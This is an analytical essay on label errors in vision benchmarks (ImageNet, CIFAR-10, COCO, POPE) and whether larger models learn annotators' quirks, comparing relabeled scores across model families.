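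The top 12 networks on corrected labels are all from PyTorch, and only Inception v3 does better in Keras than in PyTorch. The two libraries' versions of a network can differ in their trained weights and in how the software resizes and crops images. If the flagging network also came from PyTorch, shared image preparation could have made the other PyTorch networks more likely to agree with it. The Keras networks may also have been less accurate. Either way, comparing a PyTorch ResNet-18 with a Keras NASNet-Large changes both the library and the size of the network.

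The best evidence for the capacity hypothesis comes from four Keras networks: NASNet-Large, Xception, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Inception v3. They match more original labels than any of the others, and of their answers that match either label, 19% to 23% match the original. They are also among the most accurate networks overall. This is consistent with strong networks having learned some labeling habits, but all four also use larger input images than the ResNets do, and most differ substantially from the ResNets in design. They may therefore resemble the flagging network less, which would raise their scores on the original labels without any extra fitting to those labels.

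### When does ResNet-18 overtake ResNet-50?

Northcutt and colleagues also estimated how common mislabeled images would have to be for a small network to outperform a larger one on a whole test. They simulated noisier tests by randomly removing correctly labeled images while keeping the entire correctable set. According to the abstract, ResNet-18 outperforms ResNet-50 on corrected labels "if the prevalence of originally mislabeled test examples increases by just 6%". The increase is six percentage points, from 2.9% to about 9%, so the prevalence has to triple.

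Their calculation is a weighted average. If N is the noise prevalence, a network's accuracy is

accuracy = N × accuracy on the correctable set + (1 − N) × accuracy on the rest.

PyTorch's ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 match about 69.8% and 76.1% of the original labels in the full validation set. Using these figures as an approximation for the rest, the two networks are equally accurate when

N × 82.4 + (1 − N) × 69.8 = N × 73.7 + (1 − N) × 76.1.

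ResNet-18 leads ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the correctable set and trails it by 6.3 points elsewhere. The two models would therefore tie if correctable images made up 6.3 / (6.3 + 8.7), or about 42%, of the total. At the published crossing point of 9%, ResNet-50 would still lead, 75.9% to 70.9%.

The full validation set includes the correctable set and the 1,488 images that the team left out, so it only approximates "the rest". Removing the correctable set from the overall scores moves the crossing point to about 43%, assuming that both networks match equally many original labels among the omitted images. If ResNet-50 matched all 1,488 and ResNet-18 matched none, the crossing point would still be about 28%. The published 9% is therefore incompatible with the scores of the two PyTorch networks.

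The likely explanation is that the comparison involves the Keras version of ResNet-50. The figure behind the claim plots seven networks, including a ResNet-50 from each library, but its caption refers only to "ResNet-50". In the 2021 workshop version of the paper, Northcutt and colleagues give the crossing more precisely as 8.6%. To cross ResNet-18 there, the Keras ResNet-50 would need an overall accuracy of about 71.4%, less than two points above ResNet-18's.

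Such a low score is plausible because Northcutt had earlier tested both libraries' networks in *benchmarking keras pytorch* (posted as cgnorthcutt) and reported that Keras networks usually score below their published accuracies. The figure also marks a crossing at 43%, which matches the calculated crossing for the two PyTorch networks, but the caption doesn't name the pair and other networks may cross nearby.

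If this explanation is right, the 9% figure is calculated correctly, but the abstract describes the comparison misleadingly. It compares ResNet-18 with a copy of ResNet-50 that is barely more accurate overall, so a small change in the test can reverse their order. When both networks come from PyTorch, the share of mislabeled images has to rise from 2.9% to 43% before the order reverses. To reach 43%, the simulation removes 96% of the correctly labeled images, leaving about 1,900 alongside the 1,428 mislabeled ones.

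Even the higher figure may not apply to noisier datasets. Northcutt and colleagues expect their reduced tests to represent applications with more label errors, and they suggest using smaller models for such data. But the simulation gives more weight to errors that one network found, and therefore to any advantage ResNet-18 gained from resembling that network. It also changes only the test set. In an application with more label errors, the training labels would usually be noisier too, and the simulation cannot show which network would be more accurate after learning from them.

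## Whether size, training length or label supervision is the cause

ResNet-18 and NASNet-Large differ in design, training and image preparation as well as size, so their ranks on mislabeled images cannot show which difference matters. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. As in the whippet example, a network that learns the labelers' habits should become more accurate on the original labels and less accurate on corrected ones, while one that copies random errors should become less accurate on both.

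### Longer training

Beyer and colleagues trained ResNets of three sizes for 90, 270 and 900 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. They expected long training to do harm, because earlier work had found that networks fit noisy labels late in training. The table gives the median accuracy of three runs.

| Network | Scored on | 90 epochs | 270 epochs | 900 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
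| ResNet-50 | Original labels | 76.0% | 76.9% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ReaL | 82.5% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Original labels | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-101 | ReaL | 83.7% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Original labels | 78.0% | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | ReaL | 84.1% | 83.8% | 82.3% |

Between 90 and 270 epochs, ResNet-152 gains 0.3 points on the original labels and loses 0.3 on ReaL, as expected if it is learning labeling habits. ResNet-101 shows the same pattern with smaller changes, while ResNet-50 still improves on both. Even the larger changes are small, since 0.3 points is about 150 images.

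The effect of training length is clearer in ResNet-50 alone, because the network's size is fixed and cannot explain a change in accuracy. After 900 epochs, it matches almost as many original labels as after 90, but its ReaL accuracy is 0.9 points lower, a loss of about 420 images. The longer-trained network therefore gives fewer valid answers that differ from the original label, or more original labels that ReaL rejects.

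After 900 epochs, ResNet-152 has lost 0.9 points on the original labels and 1.8 on ReaL, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 for ResNet-50. The larger network's additional loss is nearly the same on both sets of labels (0.8 and 0.9 points). Memorizing random errors would have this effect, whereas learning the labels' habits would have made the additional loss smaller on the original labels than on ReaL. In all three networks, the ReaL score falls 0.8 or 0.9 points further than the original score, so long training seems to favor the original labels by about the same amount whatever the network's size.

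Training length can produce a reversal like the one between ResNet-18 and NASNet-Large. ResNet-50 trained for 270 epochs scores higher on ReaL than ResNet-152 trained for 900, 82.9% to 82.3%, although it scores slightly lower on the original labels. With equal training, ResNet-152 stays ahead on ReaL throughout.

### Larger networks of the same design

ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50. After 90 epochs, it leads by 2.0 points on the original labels and 1.6 on ReaL, so its ReaL lead is about 80% as large. This is close to the pattern across Beyer and colleagues' 30 published models, where, at this level of accuracy, each extra point on the original labels goes with about 0.87 on ReaL. After 900 epochs, ResNet-152 leads by 1.2 points on the original labels and 0.7 on ReaL. That percentage may have fallen, but because the scores are rounded to a tenth of a point,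 it could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

The same list of 30 models includes three versions of ResNeXt-101. One was trained only on ImageNet. The second is the same size but was first trained to predict hashtags on Instagram pictures. The third had the same pretraining as the second but has roughly nine times as many parameters.

| ResNeXt-101 | Original labels | ReaL | ReaL points per original point |
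|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 79.18% | 85.18% | |
| With Instagram pretraining | 82.65% | 88.19% | 0.87 |
| With Instagram pretraining, much wider | 85.40% | 89.11% | 0.33 |

Almost all of the gain from additional pictures carries over, but only a third of the gain from size does. This is the strongest apparent evidence in the list that size helps a network fit the original labels, but two other factors could together explain the low figure for size. Gains carry over less at higher accuracy whatever their cause, with a slope of about 0.52 in this range. The middle network was also one of the six whose suggestions ReaL's raters saw, which may have raised its score. If it gained half a point this way, correcting for that would bring the wider network's slope to about 0.52 as well.

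### Removing suspicious training labels

If networks learn their errors from the training labels, fixing those labels and retraining should help. In a similar test, Beyer and colleagues split ImageNet's training images into ten parts, trained BiT-L on nine and used it to predict the labels of the tenth. They repeated this until every image had a prediction, then removed the images whose original label differed from BiT-L's prediction, which left about 90% of the training set.

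They also replaced the standard softmax loss with a sigmoid loss. Under softmax, the probabilities of all classes sum to one, so a second valid label can gain probability only if the first loses it. The sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The table shows the effect of each change on networks trained for 900 epochs.

| Training for 900 epochs | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, ReaL | ResNet-152, original | ResNet-152, ReaL |
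|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 81.6% | 77.1% | 82.3% |
| Sigmoid loss | 76.9% | 82.7% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Cleaned labels | 77.4% | 83.3% | 79.0% | 84.4% |
| Cleaned labels and sigmoid loss | 78.5% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 84.5% |

With both changes, long training improves ResNet-50's accuracy. The network scores 2.5 points higher on the original labels and 1.6 points higher on ReaL than the standard network does after 90 epochs. Without the changes, long training lowered the standard network's scores by 0.1 and 0.9 points, respectively.

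Cleaning the labels alone adds 1.5 and 1.7 points for ResNet-50, and 1.9 and 2.1 for ResNet-152. The slightly larger gains for ResNet-152 suggest that bad labels hurt it more. But both networks score higher on the original labels, whereas a network that stopped following the labelers' habits should score lower. The labels that Beyer and colleagues removed must therefore have acted mostly as random noise.

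BiT-L, which was used to decide which images to keep, had learned from the other nine tenths of the same labels. It would therefore agree with any wrong label that follows a visible pattern, and the image would stay. Suppose most whippets on racetracks are labeled "greyhound". BiT-L would predict "greyhound" for them, so the cleaning would keep the mislabeled dogs and drop the few whippets on racetracks with correct labels. This kind of cleaning removes random errors but may strengthen systematic ones. ResNet-50 still shows signs of learning systematic errors after both changes: between 270 and 900 epochs, it gains 0.3 points on the original labels and loses 0.2 on ReaL.

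The benefit on ReaL is also uncertain. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on the same cleaned list for 300 epochs, using their own settings. Cleaning raised its accuracy on the original labels from 77.5% to 78.1%, but its ReaL accuracy stayed at 83.6%. In Beyer and colleagues' 270-epoch runs, cleaning had added 0.9 and 0.8 points.

### Adding the missing labels

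Yun and colleagues went further and replaced the training labels, because the original labels can be wrong for the cropped images used in training. Standard training uses a random crop of each picture, covering between 8% and 100% of it, and they estimated that 8% of these crops miss the labeled object entirely. A crop from a picture labeled "ox" may contain only the barn behind it, but the network is still trained to answer "ox".

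The ReLabel method uses EfficientNet-L2, the network from Noisy Student, to score the classes at each point of a 15-by-15 grid over every training picture. For each crop, ReLabel averages the scores inside it and uses the result as the label. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 78.9% on the original labels and 85.0% on ReaL, a gain of 1.4 points on each.

Very little of this gain seems to come from correcting wrong labels. When Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on only EfficientNet-L2's top class for each whole picture, it scored 77.5% against the original labels, the same as when it was trained on the original labels. Allowing several classes per picture raised this to 78.5%, and choosing one class per crop instead raised it to 78.4%. But EfficientNet-L2 was itself trained on the original labels, so its top predictions probably repeat many of their quirks.

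Larger ResNets gained more from ReLabel when scored on the original labels: 0.8 points for ResNet-18, 1.4 for ResNet-50 and 2.6 for ResNet-101. This may be because larger networks suffer more from bad labels, but they may also be better at learning from a strong teacher. Four EfficientNets of increasing size gained 0.6, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.8 points, with no clear trend. Yun and colleagues do not report ReaL scores by size.

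Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, located objects in the training images with a method that needs no labels, then trained a small classifier to name each object. The classifier learned from regions where ReLabel's scores supported the original label, so that it would not label the background as the main object. More than a fifth of the training images received several confident labels. The table compares networks trained from scratch on one label per image with the same networks trained on the new labels.

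| Network | Original labels, before and after | Change | ReaL, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2%, 78.7% | +0.5 | 84.1%, 85.6% | +1.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.3%, 80.2% | +0.9 | 84.7%, 86.7% | +2.0 |
| ViT-small | 81.4%, 82.0% | +0.6 | 87.0%, 88.1% | +1.1 |
| ViT-base | 83.7%, 83.4% | −0.3 | 88.2%, 88.8% | +0.6 |
| ViT-large | 84.6%, 84.3% | −0.3 | 88.6%, 89.3% | +0.7 |

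ViT-base and ViT-large match fewer original labels and give more acceptable answers, as one would expect if they had partly unlearned the habit of guessing which of several valid labels the dataset records. Chen and colleagues' networks could unlearn this habit, but they had no reason to reject an original label when it was wrong, because Chen and colleagues always kept it alongside the new ones.

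The two largest networks do not seem to have fit the quirks of the original labels more than the smaller ones did, because the shift between the two sets of labels does not grow with size. The ReaL score improves on the original score by about one point in every network except ViT-small, where the difference is half a point. The larger transformers' accuracy on the original labels falls because their overall gain is smaller. Chen and colleagues suspect that their settings, tuned for single labels, suit the larger networks less well.

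With single-label training, going from ViT-small to ViT-large adds 3.2 points on the original labels and 1.6 on ReaL. When the models are trained on the new labels, it adds 2.3 and 1.2. The gain on ReaL is about half the gain on the original labels in both cases. If large networks gained less on ReaL because they had learned which valid label the dataset records, training on several labels per image should have raised that share.

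Changing only the fine-tuning labels also shifts the scores. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, scored 84.3% on the original labels and 88.7% on ReaL after fine-tuning on single labels. After fine-tuning on Chen and colleagues' labels, it scored 83.6% and 88.9%. The model's design, size and pretraining were the same in both cases, so the change in training labels accounts for the loss of about 350 matches with the original labels.

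### Models that never trained on the original labels

The ten models that Volkov and colleagues scored on ReImageNet differ widely in how they learned. GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are multimodal language models that describe the picture in their own words, and software then matches the description to the nearest class name. The three SigLIP models match pictures with text, while EfficientNetV2, EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 were trained with labels. DINOv3 learned from unlabeled pictures, but here it classifies each picture by a vote among the original labels of the 11 most similar ImageNet training images.

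The first three columns of the table cover the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. The last two cover images with only one valid class, which matches the original label in 28,685 images and differs from it in 2,763.

| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change | Old and new label agree | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 80.92% | 46.11% |
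| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 78.88% | 45.71% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 | 77.23% | 45.93% |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 | 92.86% | 43.68% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 | 93.55% | 42.96% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 94.23% | 42.60% |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 | 94.08% | 35.87% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 93.79% | 36.74% |
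| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 | 96.00% | 36.30% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 96.91% | 35.58% |

Models that depend less on the original labels gain more from the new ones. SigLIP 2 trails DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2 on the original labels but overtakes both on ReImageNet. This is partly because the new labels accept several answers for a third of the images, which helps any model that names a valid object other than the one in the original label.

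That cannot explain the last column, where each image has only one valid class. All the models that use the original labels score about 36%, the SigLIP models about 43% and the multimodal models about 46%. GPT-5.4 names the new label on about 290 more of these images than EVA-02 does, but EVA-02 still leads overall because its 16-point lead on the images where the labels agree amounts to about 4,600 images.

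Size does not explain these groups. Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters to EVA-02's roughly 300 million, and does much better on the images where the labels disagree. Within the group that uses the original labels, DINOv3 has about 7 billion parameters and EfficientNetV2 about 200 million, yet they differ by less than a point. Size may have a slight effect within the SigLIP 2 pair, where the giant version scores 0.36 points lower than the smaller one on the images where the labels disagree, a difference of only 10 images.

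### How often models repeat a rejected label

A low score on mislabeled images does not prove that a model repeats the old label, because it may give a third answer. Volkov and colleagues do not report how often each model repeats the old label, but readers can work this out for 625 classes from an earlier study from the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*.

The study reports how often each model is correct under the old labels and how often it is correct under both the old and new labels. The difference is the share of images on which the model gives an original label that the new annotators rejected. For EVA-02, this is 90.13% − 84.37% = 5.76% of 31,250 images, or 1,800. Since 2,972 images show an ImageNet class other than the one originally recorded, EVA-02 gives the rejected label on 61% of them. The table shows the same calculation for eight models. The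 last column again excludes answers that match neither the old nor the new label.

| Model | Repeats old label | Gives a new label | Neither | Old label, as share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 39% | 31% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% | 24% | 50% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L, matched to text | 44% | 36% | 20% | 55% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 48% | 34% | 18% | 58% |
| DINOv3 7B, vote of original labels | 54% | 28% | 18% | 65% |
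| EfficientNetV2 | 55% | 28% | 17% | 66% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 58% | 29% | 13% | 66% |
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 68% |

Models that use the original labels favor them more strongly, as expected if label supervision is the cause. But models that do not use the original labels still repeat many of them. The study concludes that image-text and multimodal models do not overfit the validation labels, yet SigLIP 2 giant gives the rejected label more often than a new one. Many rejected labels must be plausible mistakes that a model can make without learning them from ImageNet. In a small multiple-choice test on 36 images with rejected labels, GPT-4o chose the new label over the rejected one and two random classes only 52% of the time.

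The effect of label supervision is therefore the excess over this common level. EVA-02 repeats about 380 more rejected labels than SigLIP 2 giant does, or 1.2% of the 31,250 images. This measure is rough because web text may also contain traces of ImageNet or of the searches used to collect its images.

### Separating labels from size and design

The models in these comparisons differ in design and training data as well as supervision. Two pairs of models reduce this problem. One is DINOv3 7B and SigLIP 2 giant, which match almost the same share of original labels across the 625 classes (84.2% and 84.1%). They are also almost equally accurate on images whose only remaining valid class is the original label (92.5% and 92.6%). DINOv3 still repeats about 180 more rejected labels than SigLIP 2, so greater overall accuracy cannot explain the difference.

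Comparing the two versions of DINOv3 comes closer to isolating a single factor. The version that matches pictures to class names gains 4.1 points from the new labels, while the version that classifies by a vote among the original labels gains 1.4. On the 1,894 images whose only valid class differs from the original, they score 36.0% and 27.1% respectively. The second version is also much larger, with 7 billion parameters compared with about 300 million, but EVA-02's score is evidence that size doesn't explain the gap. EVA-02 is about as large as the smaller DINOv3 but was trained on the original labels, and it scores 26.8%, almost the same as the larger DINOv3.

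DINOv3's visual features come from training without labels, so models seem to learn the quirks of the original labels even when they use those labels only at the last step. SimCLR also learned its features without labels, but its final classifier was trained on ImageNet's original labels, which would explain why it has no advantage over ResNet-50 on ReaL.

### Do the new labels favor some models?

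ReImageNet's annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which was trained on images and text, like the SigLIP models. If annotators sometimes accepted OpenCLIP's mistakes, similar models would score higher by making the same mistakes. Multimodal language models could benefit too, because many contain an image encoder trained on images and text. EVA-02 could also benefit, because its pretraining used features from such a model, but it does worst on the images where the labels disagree.

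Older re-annotations allow a better check because their makers did not use OpenCLIP. For each re-annotation, Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 and the multimodal models on the images that it gives a single label different from the original. They then scored the same answers against ReImageNet's labels.

| Re-annotation | Images | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02, by ReImageNet | GPT-5.4, by ReImageNet |
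|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 3,583 | 30.5% | 37.5% | 71.5% | 58.4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 1,327 | 16.4% | 29.3% | 76.7% | 58.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 388 | 60.8% | 63.7% | 68.5% | 62.1% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 1,398 | 56.3% | 57.3% | 69.8% | 64.5% |

GPT-5.4 leads on all four sets when each is scored with the labels that defined it. Its lead is 13 points on Tsipras and colleagues' images and about one point on Northcutt and colleagues'. Its advantage on mislabeled images therefore does not depend on OpenCLIP.

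The last two columns raise a more serious problem. Under ReImageNet's labels, EVA-02 leads on every set, by 13 points on ReaL's images and by 18 on those from Tsipras and colleagues. ReImageNet accepts many answers that the earlier annotators had marked wrong, and in many of these cases EVA-02 was probably giving the original label. Any set of images chosen because annotators rejected the original label will include some that they rejected wrongly, and on those images the most accurate label-supervised models lose the most points for correct answers.

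ReImageNet's 2,763 images probably have the same problem to some degree. In the 625-class study, GPT-4o gave a valid class that differed from the new label on about half of the images whose original label had been rejected. Annotators later accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of these cases, so roughly a quarter of the labels on such images changed when they were reviewed again. Errors on hard-to-identify animals don't fully explain the gap between EVA-02 and SigLIP, since *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* left out most of those classes and found a similar gap.

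A stricter test would use only images on which ReaL and ReImageNet both reject the original label and agree on its replacement, and would count how often each model repeats the original label. Both sets of labels are public, so researchers could run this test on existing models. To test the effect of size, they would need to compare several sizes of the same network, trained in the same way.

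## Whether other re-annotated vision datasets show the same pattern

If large models generally fit the habits of the people who labeled their data, correcting the labels of other datasets should lower large models' scores relative to those of small models. Relabeling can change scores without changing the ranking, swap models with similar scores, or move small models above much larger ones. Only the last would repeat the reversal that Northcutt and colleagues reported for ImageNet. Such a reversal would support their explanation only if it also appeared among models of the same design.

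### Eighteen images in CIFAR-10

Northcutt and colleagues applied the same correction procedure to CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Their network flagged 275 images, and workers rejected the labels of 54. The workers reached no majority on 32 of these and chose neither label for 4, which left a correctable set of 18. The table shows how many of the 18 labels each of 13 networks matched. Each image changes a network's match rate by 5.6 percentage points.

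| Network | Original labels matched | Corrected labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 (27.8%) | 12 (66.7%) |
| VGG-13 | 5 (27.8%) | 9 (50.0%) |
| VGG-16 | 8 (44.4%) | 8 (44.4%) |
| VGG-19 | 9 (50.0%) | 7 (38.9%) |
| ResNet-18 | 8 (44.4%) | 10 (55.6%) |
| ResNet-34 | 5 (27.8%) | 10 (55.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | 7 (38.9%) | 8 (44.4%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 7 (38.9%) | 9 (50.0%) |
| DenseNet-161 | 7 (38.9%) | 9 (50.0%) |
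| DenseNet-169 | 8 (44.4%) | 9 (50.0%) |
| MobileNetV2 | 7 (38.9%) | 5 (27.8%) |
| Inception v3 | 8 (44.4%) | 6 (33.3%) |
| GoogLeNet | 10 (55.6%) | 7 (38.9%) |

The VGG networks fit the claim about capacity well, since each deeper version matches fewer corrected labels. The ResNets decline slightly, and the DenseNets don't decline. MobileNetV2, one of the smallest networks on the list, does worst.

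VGG-11 matches the corrected label on five more images than VGG-19. In the case most favorable to the claim, it matches the seven that VGG-19 matches and five others. If each of those five images were equally likely to favor either network, all five would favor the same one one time in 16. That is weak evidence even for a pair chosen in advance, and this pair is one of 78 among the 13 networks. As on ImageNet, the two columns are not independent evidence, since VGG-11 gives either the original or the corrected label on 17 of the 18 images and VGG-19 does so on 16. The network that flagged the images was also a VGG, of unstated depth, which may favor the VGG networks most similar to it.

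According to the paper's abstract, VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19 if mislabeled images become "just 5%" more common. The test set currently has 18 of these images, or 0.18% of the total. Raising their share to 5% means discarding about 97% of the correctly labeled images, which leaves about 340. If VGG-11 had matched two fewer corrected labels, it would have overtaken VGG-19 at a share of about 8% instead.

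CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes for each CIFAR-10 test image, would provide a better sample. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts a label as wrong when the most common vote is for another class, which happens for 0.8% of the images, or about 80. Scoring the VGG family on these images would avoid the bias from using a network to flag images and make the sample about four times as large.

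### When the label is an outline

COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, is the standard dataset for finding objects in photographs. It has about 123,000 labeled images and 80 object categories. Each object's label includes a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. Annotators drew the masks by clicking around the object's edge, so the outlines are polygons.

A detector's mask counts as correct if it has the right category and overlaps the annotator's mask enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. The usual score, average precision (AP), combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. It averages the result over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

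COCO's drawing tool could not erase the inside of a polygon, so masks of scissors and cups cover the gaps in their handles. Suppose a cup covers 100 pixels and its handle encloses 20 pixels of background, so the annotator's mask covers 120. A detector that leaves the gap open has an IoU of 100/120, or 0.83, and passes seven of COCO's ten IoU thresholds, while one that fills the gap passes all ten. If the annotator's mask left the gap open, these results would be reversed.

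Filled gaps are an annotation quirk because they are predictable from the image. The exact corners of a polygon are closer to random errors, since they depend on where the annotator clicked. A detector trained on many such polygons is unlikely to reproduce any particular corner and may learn a boundary closer to the object's real outline.

### Fifty detectors on refined masks

In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) refined COCO's masks and rescored 50 published detectors. They redrew the boundaries with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general model for outlining objects, then checked every validation mask by hand and found that about 900 needed further work. They also added missing objects, mostly from LVIS, a more thorough annotation of the same photographs. The validation set grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689, and about 2,000 masks gained holes.

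All 50 detectors score higher on the refined masks, although all had trained on the original ones. The table gives the AP of some of them, grouped by design and then ordered by size.

| Detector | Original masks | Refined masks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade ViTDet-B | 46.7 | 51.4 | 4.7 |
| Cascade ViTDet-L | 50.0 | 55.4 | 5.4 |
| Cascade ViTDet-H | 51.0 | 56.7 | 5.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 44.6 | 50.1 | 5.5 |
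| Mask2Former, Swin-S | 46.0 | 51.7 | 5.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | 46.4 | 52.2 | 5.8 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-L | 49.7 | 56.4 | 6.7 |

Within each design, detectors of different sizes keep the same ranking, and the larger ones gain more, both in absolute terms and relative to their original scores (10% for ViTDet-B and 11% for ViTDet-H). If size mainly helped a detector imitate the original outlines, the larger detectors should have gained less.

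The ranking does change between designs. Mask2Former with the Swin-L backbone trails ViTDet-L by 0.3 points on the original masks and leads it by 1.0 on the refined ones. It also overtakes a simpler version of ViTDet-H, which has a much larger backbone and scores 50.2 on the original masks and 55.9 on the refined ones. The difference in design explains this better than the difference in size. ViTDet predicts a box and then a mask inside it, while Mask2Former starts from a set of learned vectors, repeatedly updates them with information from the image, and turns them into masks. Singh and colleagues found that Mask2Former's outlines are visibly sharper, and other detectors of its type move up the ranking in the same way.

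Part of this advantage may come from SAM. For four strong detectors, redrawing the boundaries alone raised the average AP from 49.6 to 57.3, and the later additions lowered it to 55.5. A detector whose outlines resemble SAM's therefore benefits. However, Singh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred SAM's masks to ViTDet's, even though ViTDet scored higher on COCO. This suggests that the new outlines are also better.

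Detectors do learn some of COCO's quirks. In 11 of the 80 categories, including scissors, donuts and dining tables, four strong detectors score lower on average after the labels are corrected. Singh and colleagues found that the predictions included scissors without holes and tables that included the objects standing on them. They averaged the four detectors' scores, so this result does not show whether the larger detectors learned the quirks more thoroughly.

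A training experiment suggests that mask quality can matter as much as model size. A ViTDet-B trained on refined masks nearly matched a ViTDet-L, about three times as large, trained on the original masks.

### One detector trained on two drawing styles

Before COCO's masks were refined with SAM, the annotation company Sama had up to 500 people at a time review all 123,287 images. They started from the existing labels, which they could keep, change or delete. They drew tighter outlines with nearly twice as many corners and split crowds into individuals. The new dataset, Sama-COCO, has more objects than the original in 47 of the 80 categories.

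In *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023) trained the same ResNet-50 detector once on each set of labels, keeping all training settings fixed. The table gives the detector's mask AP.

| Trained on | Scored on original COCO | Scored on Sama-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 37.2 | 36.5 |
| Sama-COCO | 34.9 | 38.9 |

Each version of the detector beats the other by more than two points on the kind of labels it was trained on. The two have the same size and design, so the training labels must be responsible. Among other things, the detector learns how to treat an object in front of another. For a man wearing a tie, the original mask of the person includes the tie, while Sama's annotators cut it out. Both conventions are reasonable, so a model that loses points after a change of labels has not necessarily learned mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues say that neither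 dataset is better.

They also suggest that larger networks may fit the bias in the outlines and so inflate their scores, but they could not test this because they used only one network. Larger detectors gain more on SAM's masks, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for the overall score.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a rough ceiling by scoring one set of human annotations against the other. The annotations reach only 47 to 48 AP for boxes and 41 to 42 for masks, and some leading detectors score higher for boxes. They take this as a sign that networks overfit details of the training annotations. Yet a ResNet-50 detector in the COCO refinement study reaches 42.3 for masks on the original labels, so a model does not have to be large to pass this ceiling. The comparison is also uneven, because AP rewards detectors for ranking their guesses by confidence, and the annotations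 have no confidence scores. *Label Convergence* (2024) proposes a modified score so that models can be compared directly with the limit set by contradictory annotations.

Other work on COCO provides little evidence about model size. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) flags 25,144 annotations, or 2.8%, for manual review. In *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025), training on refined labels raised Faster R-CNN from 34.3 to 35.4 AP on Sama-COCO and Libra R-CNN from 34.9 to 36.3, so Libra R-CNN stayed ahead.

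### Yes-or-no questions about objects

POPE, a test built on COCO's labels, checks whether models that take both images and text report objects that are not there. It uses 500 images and questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions should get the answer "yes". The three versions of the test share the "yes" questions but differ in how the absent objects are chosen.

For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-annotate all 500 images. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Typical mistakes were a scooter labeled as a motorcycle and a kite labeled as an umbrella. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong, and 4.3% were ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models.

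POPE's main score is F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct "yes" answers, FP counts objects wrongly reported and FN counts objects missed. The table shows each model's mean F1 over the three versions, for three families of models. The number in a model's name is its approximate parameter count in billions.

| Model | Answers "yes" on POPE | F1, original | F1, corrected | Rank, original to corrected |
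|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% | 91.1% | 4 to 12 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 1 to 10 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 43.7% | 86.9% | 92.1% | 15 to 7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% | 94.1% | 12 to 2 |
| Ovis2-1B | 48.7% | 88.8% | 92.2% | 9 to 6 |
| Ovis2-2B | 49.3% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 6 to 9 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% | 94.2% | 3 to 1 |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 2 to 3 |
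| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% | 92.9% | 14 to 4 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 40.7% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 16 to 8 |

The rank correlation between the 17 models' rankings on the original and revised labels is almost zero, so the order changed as much as it did on ImageNet's mislabeled images. But the original scores were close, with only 1.4 points between first and twelfth place. The InternVL family is also evidence against the claim that larger models fit the quirks of the original labels, since its two largest models rise in the ranking and the two smaller ones fall.

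How readily a model answers "yes" predicts its gain much better. The eight models that answer "yes" to at most 46% of the original questions all gain more than 4 points, while the other nine, which answer "yes" to more than 48%, gain at most 3.4. InternVL2.5-78B missed 254 objects under COCO's original labels but misses only 78 under the corrected ones. The 26B model's misses fall from 98 to 12. The number of objects each model wrongly reports as present hardly changes, so most of the smaller model's lead had come from answering "yes" where the label was wrong or doubtful.

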